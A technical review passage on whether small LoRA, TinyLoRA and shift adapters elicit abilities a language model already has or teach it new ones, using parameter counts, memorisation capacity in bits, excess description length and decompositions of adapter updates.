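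Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5 already had useful reasoning habits before RL. Zeng and colleagues attribute this head start to the large amount of synthetic text in its pretraining, which left even the pretrained-only models able to follow instructions and check their own work. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL, its reasoning habits hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that checked a result or worked through cases rose about three- to fourfold. If Llama has to change more to reason well, it should need a larger update, whether or not Qwen had seen the test.

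Problems written after a model's training data ends could distinguish the two explanations, because a small adapter should help with them if it draws out a method but not if it draws out remembered answers. None of the six tests used for TinyLoRA came long enough after the Qwen2.5 models to show which explanation is right.

### Larger models need smaller updates

Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to come within 95% of their best performance on GSM8K, even though larger models have more matrices to adapt. One would expect this if larger models contain more ready-made skills. Morris and colleagues suggest that a handful of parameters might be enough to adapt models with trillions of parameters to many tasks.

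*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found a sharper divide between larger and smaller models with less training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The 32-billion-parameter version improved substantially at reasoning. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting held-out text of the same kind, so they evidently learned something about how such reasoning is written.

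The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially even when trained with a rank-1 LoRA, which had 0.03% as many trainable parameters as ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the model already had most of the abilities that the long solutions require, and that it didn't improve just because ordinary fine-tuning changes more parameters in a larger model.

Size seems to matter mainly as a rough guide to what a model has already learned. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on a large scale to imitate R1's reasoning. The best version solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 7 for the model before RL, and cost about $9 to reproduce. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adapter quickly learns the form of reasoning that RL rewards and leaves the model's knowledge largely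 unchanged. These were ordinary LoRAs, thousands of times larger than TinyLoRA, and the best score was selected from several runs. Still, a model of this size had gained little from 29 examples, while this one improved with a modest adapter after earlier training had given it a capability to elicit.

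## How much new information an adapter can store

Ordinary LoRAs can store a great deal of new information, which is why an adapter's small size can be evidence of elicitation. If no adapter could store anything new, every gain would come from the base model, and a gain from a LoRA with ten million parameters would be as good evidence of elicitation as a gain from one with 13.

### Facts and procedures that small LoRAs have learned

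Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 LoRAs on the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions the model had never answered correctly under any of several prompts. An adapter could learn all of 500 new facts, or 98% of 3,000. The training also did some harm, since in almost all runs more facts moved from known towards unknown than the other way.

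Invented facts make a cleaner test of what an adapter can store, because a model may already hold a real fact in some form even if it gets the question wrong every time. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired fictional names with made-up phone numbers. LoRAs on two 8-billion-parameter models learned to recall the numbers exactly, up to a limit that rose with the rank. The base models could not have known these numbers, so the adapters must have stored them.

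A small LoRA can also teach a model a procedure. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B on two kinds of spatial problem. One gives an observer's position and heading on a map and asks whether a landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. The other, StepGame, requires chaining statements such as "T is north east of W". The model usually got stuck in a loop while reasoning, so they started from a version with a published patch that mostly prevents this. The patched model scored 22% on the map problems and 34% on StepGame, and explaining the method in the prompt did not help. With a rank-1 LoRA of 676,416 parameters, trained on 7,168 worked solutions, it scored 100% and 98.8%.

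Some of this could be elicitation, because the original model solved about a quarter of the StepGame problems when the researchers had it reason in its visible answer, which avoided the loop. But on the map problems, it still did little better than always giving the same answer. The skills the adapters learned were also narrow. When the researchers left certain pairings of heading and answer out of the training data, adapters solved only a third to a half of the map problems with those pairings, even though the data included each heading and each answer in other pairings. The rank-1 adapter also applied the StepGame procedure to questions about distance, where accuracy fell from over 90% to 2% or less. A rank-1 LoRA therefore has enough capacity to both teach one skill and suppress another.

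### Capacity in bits

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured an adapter's capacity by training it to memorise random sequences. Each sequence has 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits.

A model that gives a token probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so the more confidently it predicts a sequence, the fewer bits the sequence takes. The number of memorised bits is

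memorised bits = 704 − bits needed to encode the sequence with the adapted model

or zero if the result is negative. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits, so the adapter has memorised 640. As the researchers add sequences, the total rises and then levels off. They take the highest total as the adapter's capacity. Neither pretraining nor the other sequences can help the model predict a random one, so every memorised bit must come from training on that sequence. As a check, the adapted models showed almost no memorised bits on random sequences they had not trained on.

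The longest runs used a small model with 2.2 million parameters and lasted 256,000 training steps.

| What the researchers trained | Parameters trained | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
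| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

A LoRA stores somewhat less per parameter than full fine-tuning, and the amount depends on where in the model its parameters are. The MLP adapter held 1.5 times as much as an attention adapter of nearly equal size, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B the ratio was more than four. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a rank-1 LoRA with 1.15 million parameters stored 2.0 bits per parameter, or about 2.3 million bits. This figure is a lower bound because it was still rising when the run ended at 16,000 steps.

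An adapter can store new information even when its base model has learned nothing. On a frozen network with random weights, a rank-16 LoRA at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output scores were too small to make any token very likely. When Tan, Du and Feng also trained one number that scales those scores, the LoRA stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained model with the same addition.

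*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) reports that LoRA did much better on a pretrained language model than on a randomly initialised copy at the same rank. Its theory also implies that a lower rank is enough when the frozen model is closer to the desired one. Training the same adapter on random weights is therefore a useful control. If it does as well there as on the pretrained model, the adapter itself has learned the task. If it does much worse, the pretrained weights supply something the task needs, though not necessarily the whole ability.

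### When an adapter falls short

An adapter can fail to learn something even when it has room to store it. In the phone-number experiments, recall held up as the list grew and then dropped sharply, at shorter lengths for low-rank adapters. Back and colleagues describe this as a finite capacity under a fixed training set-up. The lists had at most 20,000 tokens, which could carry no more than about 340,000 bits even if every token were drawn at random from Llama's whole vocabulary. A rank-2 LoRA on this model has about 6 million parameters, which could store about 12 million bits at two bits per parameter. The limit probably came from the training, since the adapters trained for only 1,500 steps.

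This may also explain why results differ on which rank stores the most per parameter. Back and colleagues found that it was around rank 4, while in the longer runs on random sequences the amount stored per parameter rose from rank 1 to rank 16. Large adapters store less per parameter when the training or the list is too short to fill them.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *How LoRA Remembers?* that exact recall can depend heavily on the training method. An adapter can predict a text well on average and still fail to reproduce it, because one wrong token can cause errors in all the text after it. A correct token with a probability above one half is always the most likely choice, so the researchers concentrated training on correct tokens below that level. With a rank-32 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised exact recall of phone numbers from 47% under ordinary fine-tuning to 96%, without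 changing the adapter's size.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that it learned less. In later experiments with ranks from 1 to 512, Thinking Machines found that the result depends mostly on the amount of data relative to the adapter's size. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning. As training went on, adapters with lower ranks fell behind first, though they kept learning more slowly. LoRA's performance also suffered more than full fine-tuning's when each training step used a large batch of examples. Raising the rank did not help, so the adapter's limited capacity was not the cause.

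RL requires an adapter to store far less information. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 sampled answers each. If each answer's score supplies at most one bit, the whole run supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. LoRA should therefore match full fine-tuning in RL, whether the training elicits an ability or teaches one. The two methods can still change the model differently when their scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

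### The counting argument

If an adapter is small enough, its size is good evidence that the capability it elicits was mostly in the base model already. The TinyLoRA adapter with 13 parameters stores each one in 16 bits, so it holds at most 13 × 16 = 208 bits. This is less than a third of the information in one random sequence from the capacity study, and only enough for 26 characters of plain text. That is far too little to store a method for reading arithmetic word problems, choosing the right operations and carrying them out, so nearly all of the method must come from the base model.

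The rank-8 LoRA that Gröger and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B has 9.2 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the rate measured for a rank-1 LoRA on a model of that size, it could hold 18.4 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. That is enough for about 26,000 of the random sequences, or several novels as plain text. Training may use very little of this capacity, however, so when the adapter succeeds at a task, training may have taught the model something new or only elicited an ability it already had.

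TinyLoRA changes millions of weights, but training sets only 13 numbers, which hold 208 bits. The base model's weights and a set of fixed random matrices determine the rest of the change. The random matrices contain no information about arithmetic unless someone chooses them by their results, and choosing the best of N options adds at most log₂ N bits. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and kept the best, which adds at most 2.8 bits. They averaged over three random seeds, but even picking the best of a thousand would have added at most 10 bits. Choices about the adapter's design may add a few more. The total is still far smaller than the number of bits needed to write out a method from scratch.

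### What a short update could still teach

Even a very small adapter can store some new information. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, and log₂ 26! is about 88 bits, so 208 bits could in principle hold two such keys, both new to the model. Gröger and colleagues trained a shift adapter with about 40,000 numbers on arbitrary rules of this kind, and it did as well as a LoRA. The counting argument therefore limits how much new information an adapter can have added, but doesn't rule out that it added some.

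How much a given number of bits can convey also depends on what the reader already knows. Thinking Machines estimates that a language model can usually encode ordinary text at about one bit per token, so 208 bits could correspond to a paragraph of about 200 tokens. A paragraph of good advice about word problems might help a model a lot, but only if the model could already read and calculate. Most of the resulting ability would therefore still come from the base model.

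Greenblatt and colleagues distinguished prompts that bring out an ability from prompts that supply it, and the same distinction applies to small updates. An update that has the same effect as the prompt "work through the problem in steps" elicits an ability the model already has, but one that has the effect of giving the model a cipher key teaches it a new one, however short the key is.

A harder case is an update that combines existing skills in a new way. Suppose a model can use coordinates to work out the compass direction of a landmark, and can convert a compass direction into one relative to an observer, but never does the second after the first. A few bits might be enough to link the two steps. Gröger and colleagues say that a model already had a capacity if a constant vector can bring it out on inputs absent from training. A new link could also pass this test, because the connected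 steps may work on any input.

A model can have two skills without being able to combine them. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, adapted models could correctly write that right is south for an observer facing east, then wrongly conclude that a landmark to the south was behind the observer. If no reasonable prompt gets the base model to connect two skills, it lacked the procedure for connecting them, and an update that supplies this procedure has taught it something. The update may add only a few bits of information, with the base model supplying nearly everything else the task needs, but the adapted model would still have a capability that the base model lacked.

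## Counting the bits learned in training

An adapter's size only sets an upper limit on how much information training can put into it. A LoRA with room for 18 million bits might have absorbed nearly that many, or only 20. Donoway and colleagues propose estimating the amount absorbed with excess description length (EDL), which is calculated from losses that training software already records. If performance improves a lot but the adapter absorbs very few bits, the base model probably supplied most of what the task needs.

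### From losses to bits

Supervised training computes a loss for each example, which is high when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. Measured in bits, the loss is −log₂ p, where p is that probability. As in the tests of how much a LoRA can memorise, this is also the number of bits needed to encode the answer for a receiver who has the model's predictions. An answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1 bits. Morse code similarly gives the most common letter, E, the shortest signal. A tenth of a bit can't be sent on its own, but standard methods encode many answers together, with a total length very close to the sum of the losses.

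Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of the base model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to have a copy of her trained model. Sending its weights could take billions of bits, so she sends the answers and Bob does the training himself.

1. Both copies of the model predict the answer to the next question.
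2. Alice uses the prediction to encode the correct answer. Bob has the same prediction, so he can decode it.
3. Both train on that answer in exactly the same way, which keeps their models identical.
4. They repeat this for each remaining question.

The answers take fewer bits to send as the models improve. After the last answer, Bob can train on the whole set again as often as he likes without receiving anything more. The total length of Alice's message is therefore the sum of the losses on the first pass, each measured before the model trains on that answer.

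Some of this cost has nothing to do with learning. Even the finished model is unsure of some answers, and Alice would have to pay for that uncertainty on any new set of questions. Donoway and colleagues subtract this part:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. EDL is the area between the loss curve for the first pass and a horizontal line at L_test.

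Suppose the training set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Two models start with a loss of 1 bit, no better than tossing a coin, and both finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits. One already has the ability. Its loss is 1.0 on the first question, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the other 998, for a total of 101 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits leaves an EDL of 1 bit. The other model has to learn the task, and its loss falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 over the whole set. Its average loss is 0.55, so its total is 550 bits and its EDL is about 450. Testing the models before and after training would not distinguish them.

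A model that could already do the task under the default prompt would start with a loss of 0.1 and have an EDL of zero. A low EDL therefore indicates elicitation only if performance also improved a lot.

The formula measures the final loss on new examples because a model can memorise its training set. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* that earlier researchers had subtracted the finished model's loss on the training data, which meant they counted memorised answers as learned information. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) subtracted the lowest achievable loss instead. Their measure, surplus description length, assumes an unlimited supply of examples, and the lowest achievable loss is usually unknown. Donoway and colleagues replaced the lowest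 achievable loss with the loss the model reaches, which anyone can measure on a data set of any size.

EDL counts only information that helps with new examples. An adapter that has memorised a thousand invented phone numbers has stored a lot of information, but its EDL is about zero if the test uses other numbers. The measure is better suited to skills, because researchers can't split a skill into unrelated training and test sets as they can a collection of facts.

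### What the curves should look like

Donoway and colleagues worked out how EDL behaves in several idealised tasks. They mostly look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. Each point on the resulting curve comes from a separate training run. Looking at the whole curve is safer than picking one size, because which of two options is better can depend on the amount of data. Whitney and colleagues give the example of a learner that can use either a noisy copy of the answer or raw data that determine the answer exactly. The noisy copy works better until there are enough examples to learn the rule from the raw data.

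If the labels are random, the model can't learn anything that helps with new examples. The loss on each new label and the test loss both stay at their starting values, so EDL is about zero however long training lasts. This makes random labels a useful check on the measurement. The prediction assumes that the model initially gives each label the same probability. If it started by giving "yes" a much higher probability, training would remove this bias, and EDL would be slightly positive.

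In another idealised task, one example is enough to identify the correct rule. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and only the correct one predicts "yes" for the next question. The learner gives "yes" a probability of one eighth, so its loss on that label is 3 bits. The label rules out the other seven rules, so the loss is zero from then on. EDL stays at 3 bits as the training set grows, so EDL per example falls.

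Donoway and colleagues illustrate elicitation with the question "What is 2 + 2?" Acceptable replies include "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". A model may be able to give all of these, and a single example shows which kind the task calls for.

A yes-or-no label can thus carry more than one bit, but only when it is surprising. If the answer had been "no", it would have carried 0.19 bits and ruled out only one rule. Averaged over both answers, the label carries 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues overstate the point when they write that a label with little entropy (average information content) can still have high mutual information with the rule. Mutual information is also an average and can never exceed the label's entropy.

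Other tasks have many separate parts, and the model has to see an example of each. Suppose there are K parts, every example covers one of them at random, and knowing a part saves Δ bits on each question about it. Donoway and colleagues derive

EDL per example = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

EDL per example rises at first, peaks when n is about 1.79 times K, and then falls. With a small training set, the trained model still fails on most new questions, so its test loss is nearly as high as the starting loss, and subtracting it leaves almost nothing. EDL per example grows as the model covers more of the task, then shrinks as further examples repeat what it has already learned. Donoway and colleagues regard the early rise as the distinguishing sign of teaching.

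The same formula implies that EDL understates teaching when the training set is small. With 100 parts worth 1 bit each, ten examples teach the model roughly ten of the parts, but the EDL is only about half a bit. EDL can also be low despite a large improvement on a rare kind of question, because a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. Researchers can detect such an improvement by testing that kind of question separately.

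In the last idealised task, the model learns the format quickly and the content slowly. The format might be to begin every reply with "The answer is". Learning it produces an early burst of EDL unrelated to the ability of interest. EDL per example then drops, rises again as the model learns the content, and falls once there is nothing left to learn.

The table shows EDL per example, in bits, for invented versions of these tasks. In the bottom row, the model learns 30 bits of format within the first ten examples, while its loss on the content falls steadily from 1 bit to zero over 10,000 examples.

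| Task | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One example settles the rule | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 100 separate parts | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Format first, then content | 3.0 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Up to 1,000 examples, the values in the bottom row fall at every step, as they do in elicitation. An experiment that stopped there would miss nearly all of the teaching.

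### Experiments on language models

*Bits That Count* reports measurements of EDL in several families of language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information than elicitation to reach comparable performance.

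Donoway and colleagues preview the experiments that accompany their theory. The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the 1-billion-parameter TinyStories-1B. In elicitation, EDL per token fell steadily as the training set grew. In teaching, it rose first, as expected from the task with many separate parts. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

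The best evidence for these patterns comes from runs in which the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand, so they did not have to label a task "elicitation" or "teaching" by how much information it required. In one case, they taught a model multiplication written with the usual operator sign, then measured EDL on a target task that needed the skill. This earlier training reduced the information the model needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. Since the researchers had changed the model's prior knowledge themselves, that knowledge is the most likely cause of the difference.

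The experiments also tested when an adapter falls behind full fine-tuning. Performance dropped noticeably once EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, the limits would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and more than a million in teaching.

Donoway and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information each kind of learning requires, but they say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still open. LoRAs trained to memorise random sequences held 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, so storage capacity probably doesn't limit elicitation. The threshold for teaching is much closer to that capacity.

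Another group, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), reached similar conclusions about the size of useful updates by looking for short programs. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, they measured the length of a program that makes a given model reach a given score. The count includes the code and any prompt, adapter or training data in the program, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. To store training data compactly, they used Alice's method of encoding it with the model's own predictions.

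The experiments mainly used pretrained-only models, which scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems also used to test TinyLoRA. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. These lengths are upper limits on the information required, because nobody can search all possible programs and shorter ones may exist.

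Further improvement took far more information. The best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues mention for Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, 78.4%, took a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size they give for a single photograph. The last six points therefore took nearly 300 times as many bits as the shorter program contained. The pretrained-only version of a smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving until the programs reached about 6 gigabytes. Whether a model has an ability may therefore depend on whether the threshold is 70% or 80% accuracy, which is one reason to define a capability at a stated level of success.

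After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either SmolLM3 or Olmo3-7B. Post-training may make abilities from pretraining easier to reach. It may also have taught the models part of the task, because the post-training data for both included the GSM8K training problems.

### How far to trust the numbers

EDL depends on the training method as well as the model and the data. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. The model that already had the ability might then take 100 questions instead of two to get from 1.0 to 0.1 bits. It would end up just as good, but its EDL would rise from 1 bit to about 45. A high EDL may therefore reflect inefficient training. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same training method in any comparison.

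Small values are also hard to measure. Suppose the losses on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, and the training and test sets each have 1,000 questions. Chance would then typically move the EDL by about 22 bits in either direction. A researcher could easily distinguish 450 bits from 1 bit, but not 1 bit from zero or from 15. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting the uncertainty with each measurement, especially when the data set is small.

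The absolute numbers are also rough because the calculation subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference need not itself be an upper limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, where they use almost the same calculation to estimate how much structure a network learns from its data. They compared it with a stricter method, in which one network learns from text that another generates, and the researcher adds up the differences between their predictions. The simpler calculation usually gave results several times larger, but the two methods ranked similar data sets in much the same order.

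Finzi and colleagues trained networks from scratch, so the size of the error may differ in fine-tuning. If an error of that size affected elicitation and teaching unequally, it could account for much of a tenfold difference between them, but hardly for a hundredfold one.

Some of Olmo3-32B's jump to 72.2% may come from learning how to present answers, which would look like eliciting a mathematical skill. Format can also make elicitation look like teaching, because learning the wording and layout of someone else's worked solutions can take many bits even if the model could already solve the problems.

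Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand. Counting only the answer works well when the answer is a single word or number. It works less well when the training text includes the reasoning, because the final number is easy to predict from the line before it. The loss on that number would not include most of what the model learned about solving the problem.

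The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. In RL, the model writes its own answers, so Alice has no fixed list of answers to send. The 13-parameter TinyLoRA result came from RL and therefore has no EDL, although the adapter's size limits how much information it can hold.

### When a new rule is simple

A capability can be new to a model and still take few bits to learn. The key to a letter cipher, for example, takes about 88 bits to specify. In a similar example from image recognition, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on the same kind of images with the labels switched, so that a 3 might count as a 7. They measured what it learned by how many fewer bits it needed to encode new examples after training, and found that it had gained only a little information.

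There are 10! ways to assign ten labels to ten digits, so about 22 bits are enough to specify one. The assignment was not in the network before training, but learning it took few bits because the network could already recognise the digits.

Finzi and colleagues note that their measure is low both for random data, where the loss never falls, and for simple data, where it falls almost at once. A low EDL can likewise mean that there was nothing to learn, that the new rule was simple, or that the model already had the ability. The first possibility is easy to exclude, since performance would not improve. To decide between the other two, a researcher needs to know how hard the task is without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues express this as

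information in the model = shortest program without the model − shortest program with it

For a letter cipher, the program is short with or without the model. Without the model, it needs the key and a few lines of code, so the model contributes little. For arithmetic word problems, the program without the model would presumably be very long, so a short program that works with the model is good evidence that the model supplies most of the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the program's length without the model is difficult to estimate, and they measured only its length with the model.

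A control with random weights, like the one for LoRA, is a partial substitute. The best program found for the pretrained Olmo3-7B scored 67.6% on GSM8K, compared with 1.1% when the weights were random. So the task as a whole was not a simple rule that any network could learn from the training data, whatever the pretrained model itself needed to learn.

This control doesn't show what the remaining bits added. Suppose the task were to answer word problems written in a cipher. A network with random weights would fail at this too, and the pretrained model might need only a short update, but that update would have to contain a key the model had never seen.

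Comparing the real task with an arbitrary version of it can help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) trained one probe on a genuine linguistic task and another on a control task with arbitrary labels. On the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary labels (96.3%) than for the genuine ones (93.7%). But encoding the arbitrary labels by Alice's method took 302,000 bits, against 173,000 for the genuine ones. The genuine labels followed patterns that the probe could learn more easily, which the accuracy scores did not show.

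A researcher could do the same with an adapter by measuring EDL on the real task and on versions with the rule changed at random. Learning one cipher key should take about as many bits as learning another, because nothing in the base model favours one. If the real rule takes far fewer bits than the altered ones, the base model must already have been biased towards it, though it might not have been able to apply it. An update that connects two existing skills for the first time could also take fewer bits than an arbitrary rule, because the connection is natural.

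## What a trained adapter changes inside the model

A researcher can learn what a trained adapter does by examining what it adds to the model's hidden states. Parameter counts and training losses give little information about this. If the adapter adds the same vector for every question, it can't be computing the answers, so the base model must be computing them.

Gröger and colleagues tested how far this holds for LoRA on 18 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on 17 tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and answering science questions, and on nine behaviours. Four of the behaviours were traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate. Three were transformations, such as repeating the last word of the prompt. The other two were an arbitrary cipher and an arbitrary lookup table.

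### Splitting the adapter's effect in two

Let z(x) be the hidden state that reaches an adapted weight matrix on input x, and μ the average of z(x) over many inputs. What LoRA adds to the matrix's output is

BA z(x) = BAμ + BA(z(x) − μ)

The first term, the shared component, is the same for every input. The second, the input-specific component, varies and averages zero across inputs. Gröger and colleagues estimated μ from inputs outside the training set, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

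At rank 1, A turns the hidden state into a single number, and the adapter adds B multiplied by that number. Suppose the numbers for three questions are 9, 10 and 11. The shared component is 10 times B, and the input-specific components are −1, 0 and +1 times B. The shared component makes up about 99% of what the adapter adds, measured by squared length. But only the remaining 1% distinguishes the three questions, so a component's size doesn't show how much it matters.

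In the trained LoRAs, the shared component made up 89% of the squared length on average. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) had reported a similar result for single-layer LoRAs. The vectors one such LoRA added on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar lay along almost the same line as those it added on one of its training examples.

These similarities are less informative than they seem. Gröger and colleagues also measured the cosine between the change a LoRA makes to the hidden states for each input and the change shared across inputs. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On the 17 tasks, it averaged 0.91 for trained LoRAs and 0.84 for untrained LoRAs with random weights. Hidden states for different inputs probably have so much in common that almost any fixed matrix turns them into similar vectors.

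### What each component does alone

A better test is to run the model with only one of the two components and measure how much of the LoRA's gain over the base model remains.

| What the LoRA learned | Gain kept with only the shared component | Gain kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher and lookup table | 74% | 26% |

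The result for transformations is the most striking because the right answer is different for every prompt. The vector is the same for all prompts, so it can't contain the last word of any of them. The frozen model must find and copy that word, and the vector only makes it do so.

On the 17 tasks, the two figures add up to more than 100%, so the components overlap and either one can produce most of the gain. The second figure also depends on the method. When Gröger and colleagues estimated separate averages for the last token and the earlier tokens, and removed each where it applied, the LoRA kept 84% of its gain instead of 61%. When they used one average over the whole prompt, the order reversed, with the shared component alone keeping 70% of the gain and the rest of the update keeping 93%. These results support the claim that a constant can produce most of the gain, but not that the input-specific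 component contributes little.

The adapter also has most of its effect before the model writes anything. On six tasks and behaviours that require written answers, an adapter active only while the model read the prompt kept 83% of the gain, compared with 12% for one active only while the model wrote its answer.

### Training the constant directly

If a constant is enough, an engineer can train it without the rest of the LoRA. A shift adapter does this by learning one vector b for each layer and adding it to the hidden state h at every token:

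h′ = h + b

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers with hidden states of 1,536 numbers, so its shift adapter has 43,008 parameters, about 1/200 as many as a rank-8 LoRA. Shift adapters averaged 0.746 accuracy across the 18 models and 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for the LoRAs and 0.620 for the base models.

The shift adapter and the LoRA also seem to have learned much the same solution. One typically solved 82% of the questions that the other newly solved, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two shift adapters trained from different random seeds agreed about as often. The cosine similarity between the shift adapter's vectors and the LoRA's shared component was 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA.

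If an adapter adds the same vector whatever the question is, that suggests elicitation, because any difference between the model's answers to two questions comes from the frozen model's computation. The same reasoning applies to the bias vector that improved Gemma's detection of injected concepts. A LoRA could instead learn a new computation that depends on the question.

Adding the same constant can still affect two inputs differently, because later layers don't respond in proportion to what they receive. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs zero for any input up to 5, and the excess over 5 for any higher input. Adding 3 to an input of 1 gives 4, which leaves the output at zero, while adding 3 to an input of 4 gives 7, which raises the output to 2. A constant can therefore activate a computation on some questions and not on others.

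The constant may elicit something fairly modest on these tasks. Just over a third of the total gain comes from two data sets of articles to sort by topic, where average accuracy rose from 51% to 98% and from 64% to 90%. The models may mostly have learned how these data sets use their labels. On two sets of school science questions, where accuracy was already about 89%, they gained 2 points.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer on a harder task, mathematics problems, using RL that rewarded only correct boxed answers. On GSM8K, the base Llama-3.1-8B model reached 70.4% with the vectors, 74.2% with a rank-4 LoRA and 76.5% with full fine-tuning. The vectors also scored 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning on two small Qwen models, and LoRA closed at least half of the gap in each case. Long written solutions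 may therefore need some adjustment that varies with the input.

The starting scores in this experiment are too low to show how much reasoning the vectors elicited. The pretrained-only Llama scored 1.1% before training, probably in large part because it rarely put its answers in a box. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists a score of 84.5% for the same model without further training.

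Training the vectors greatly improves their performance. On the nine behaviours, Gröger and colleagues' shift adapters scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.17 for the best steering vectors computed from the model's hidden states without training. The fact that Xun could not release a suppressed ability with computed vectors is therefore weak evidence that a trained vector would have failed too.

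### Ciphers and lookup tables

Sinii and colleagues interpret their results on the working assumption that a constant vector can only amplify what the network already contains. The cipher and the lookup table test this assumption, because Gröger and colleagues made up both rules and no base model could have known them. The cipher replaces the first letter of the prompt according to a fixed key. The lookup table assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, and the model has to answer with the word for the prompt's first letter.

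A LoRA's shared component alone kept 84% of the gain on the cipher and 64% on the lookup table, the lowest figure for any behaviour. Nothing in the training required the LoRA to put everything in its shared component, so these figures may understate how much new content a constant can hold. When the researchers trained shift adapters directly on the two rules, the adapters learned both. In a test on five models, they did about as well as LoRA. In another test, with all 18 models and a different prompt format, they gained 0.68 over the base model and LoRA gained 0.87.

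A shift adapter can hold around 200 table entries. The models answered 99 entries correctly from a table of 100, 216 from a table of 300, and only 115 from a table of 500. LoRA recalled 95% of the 500 entries even at rank 1.

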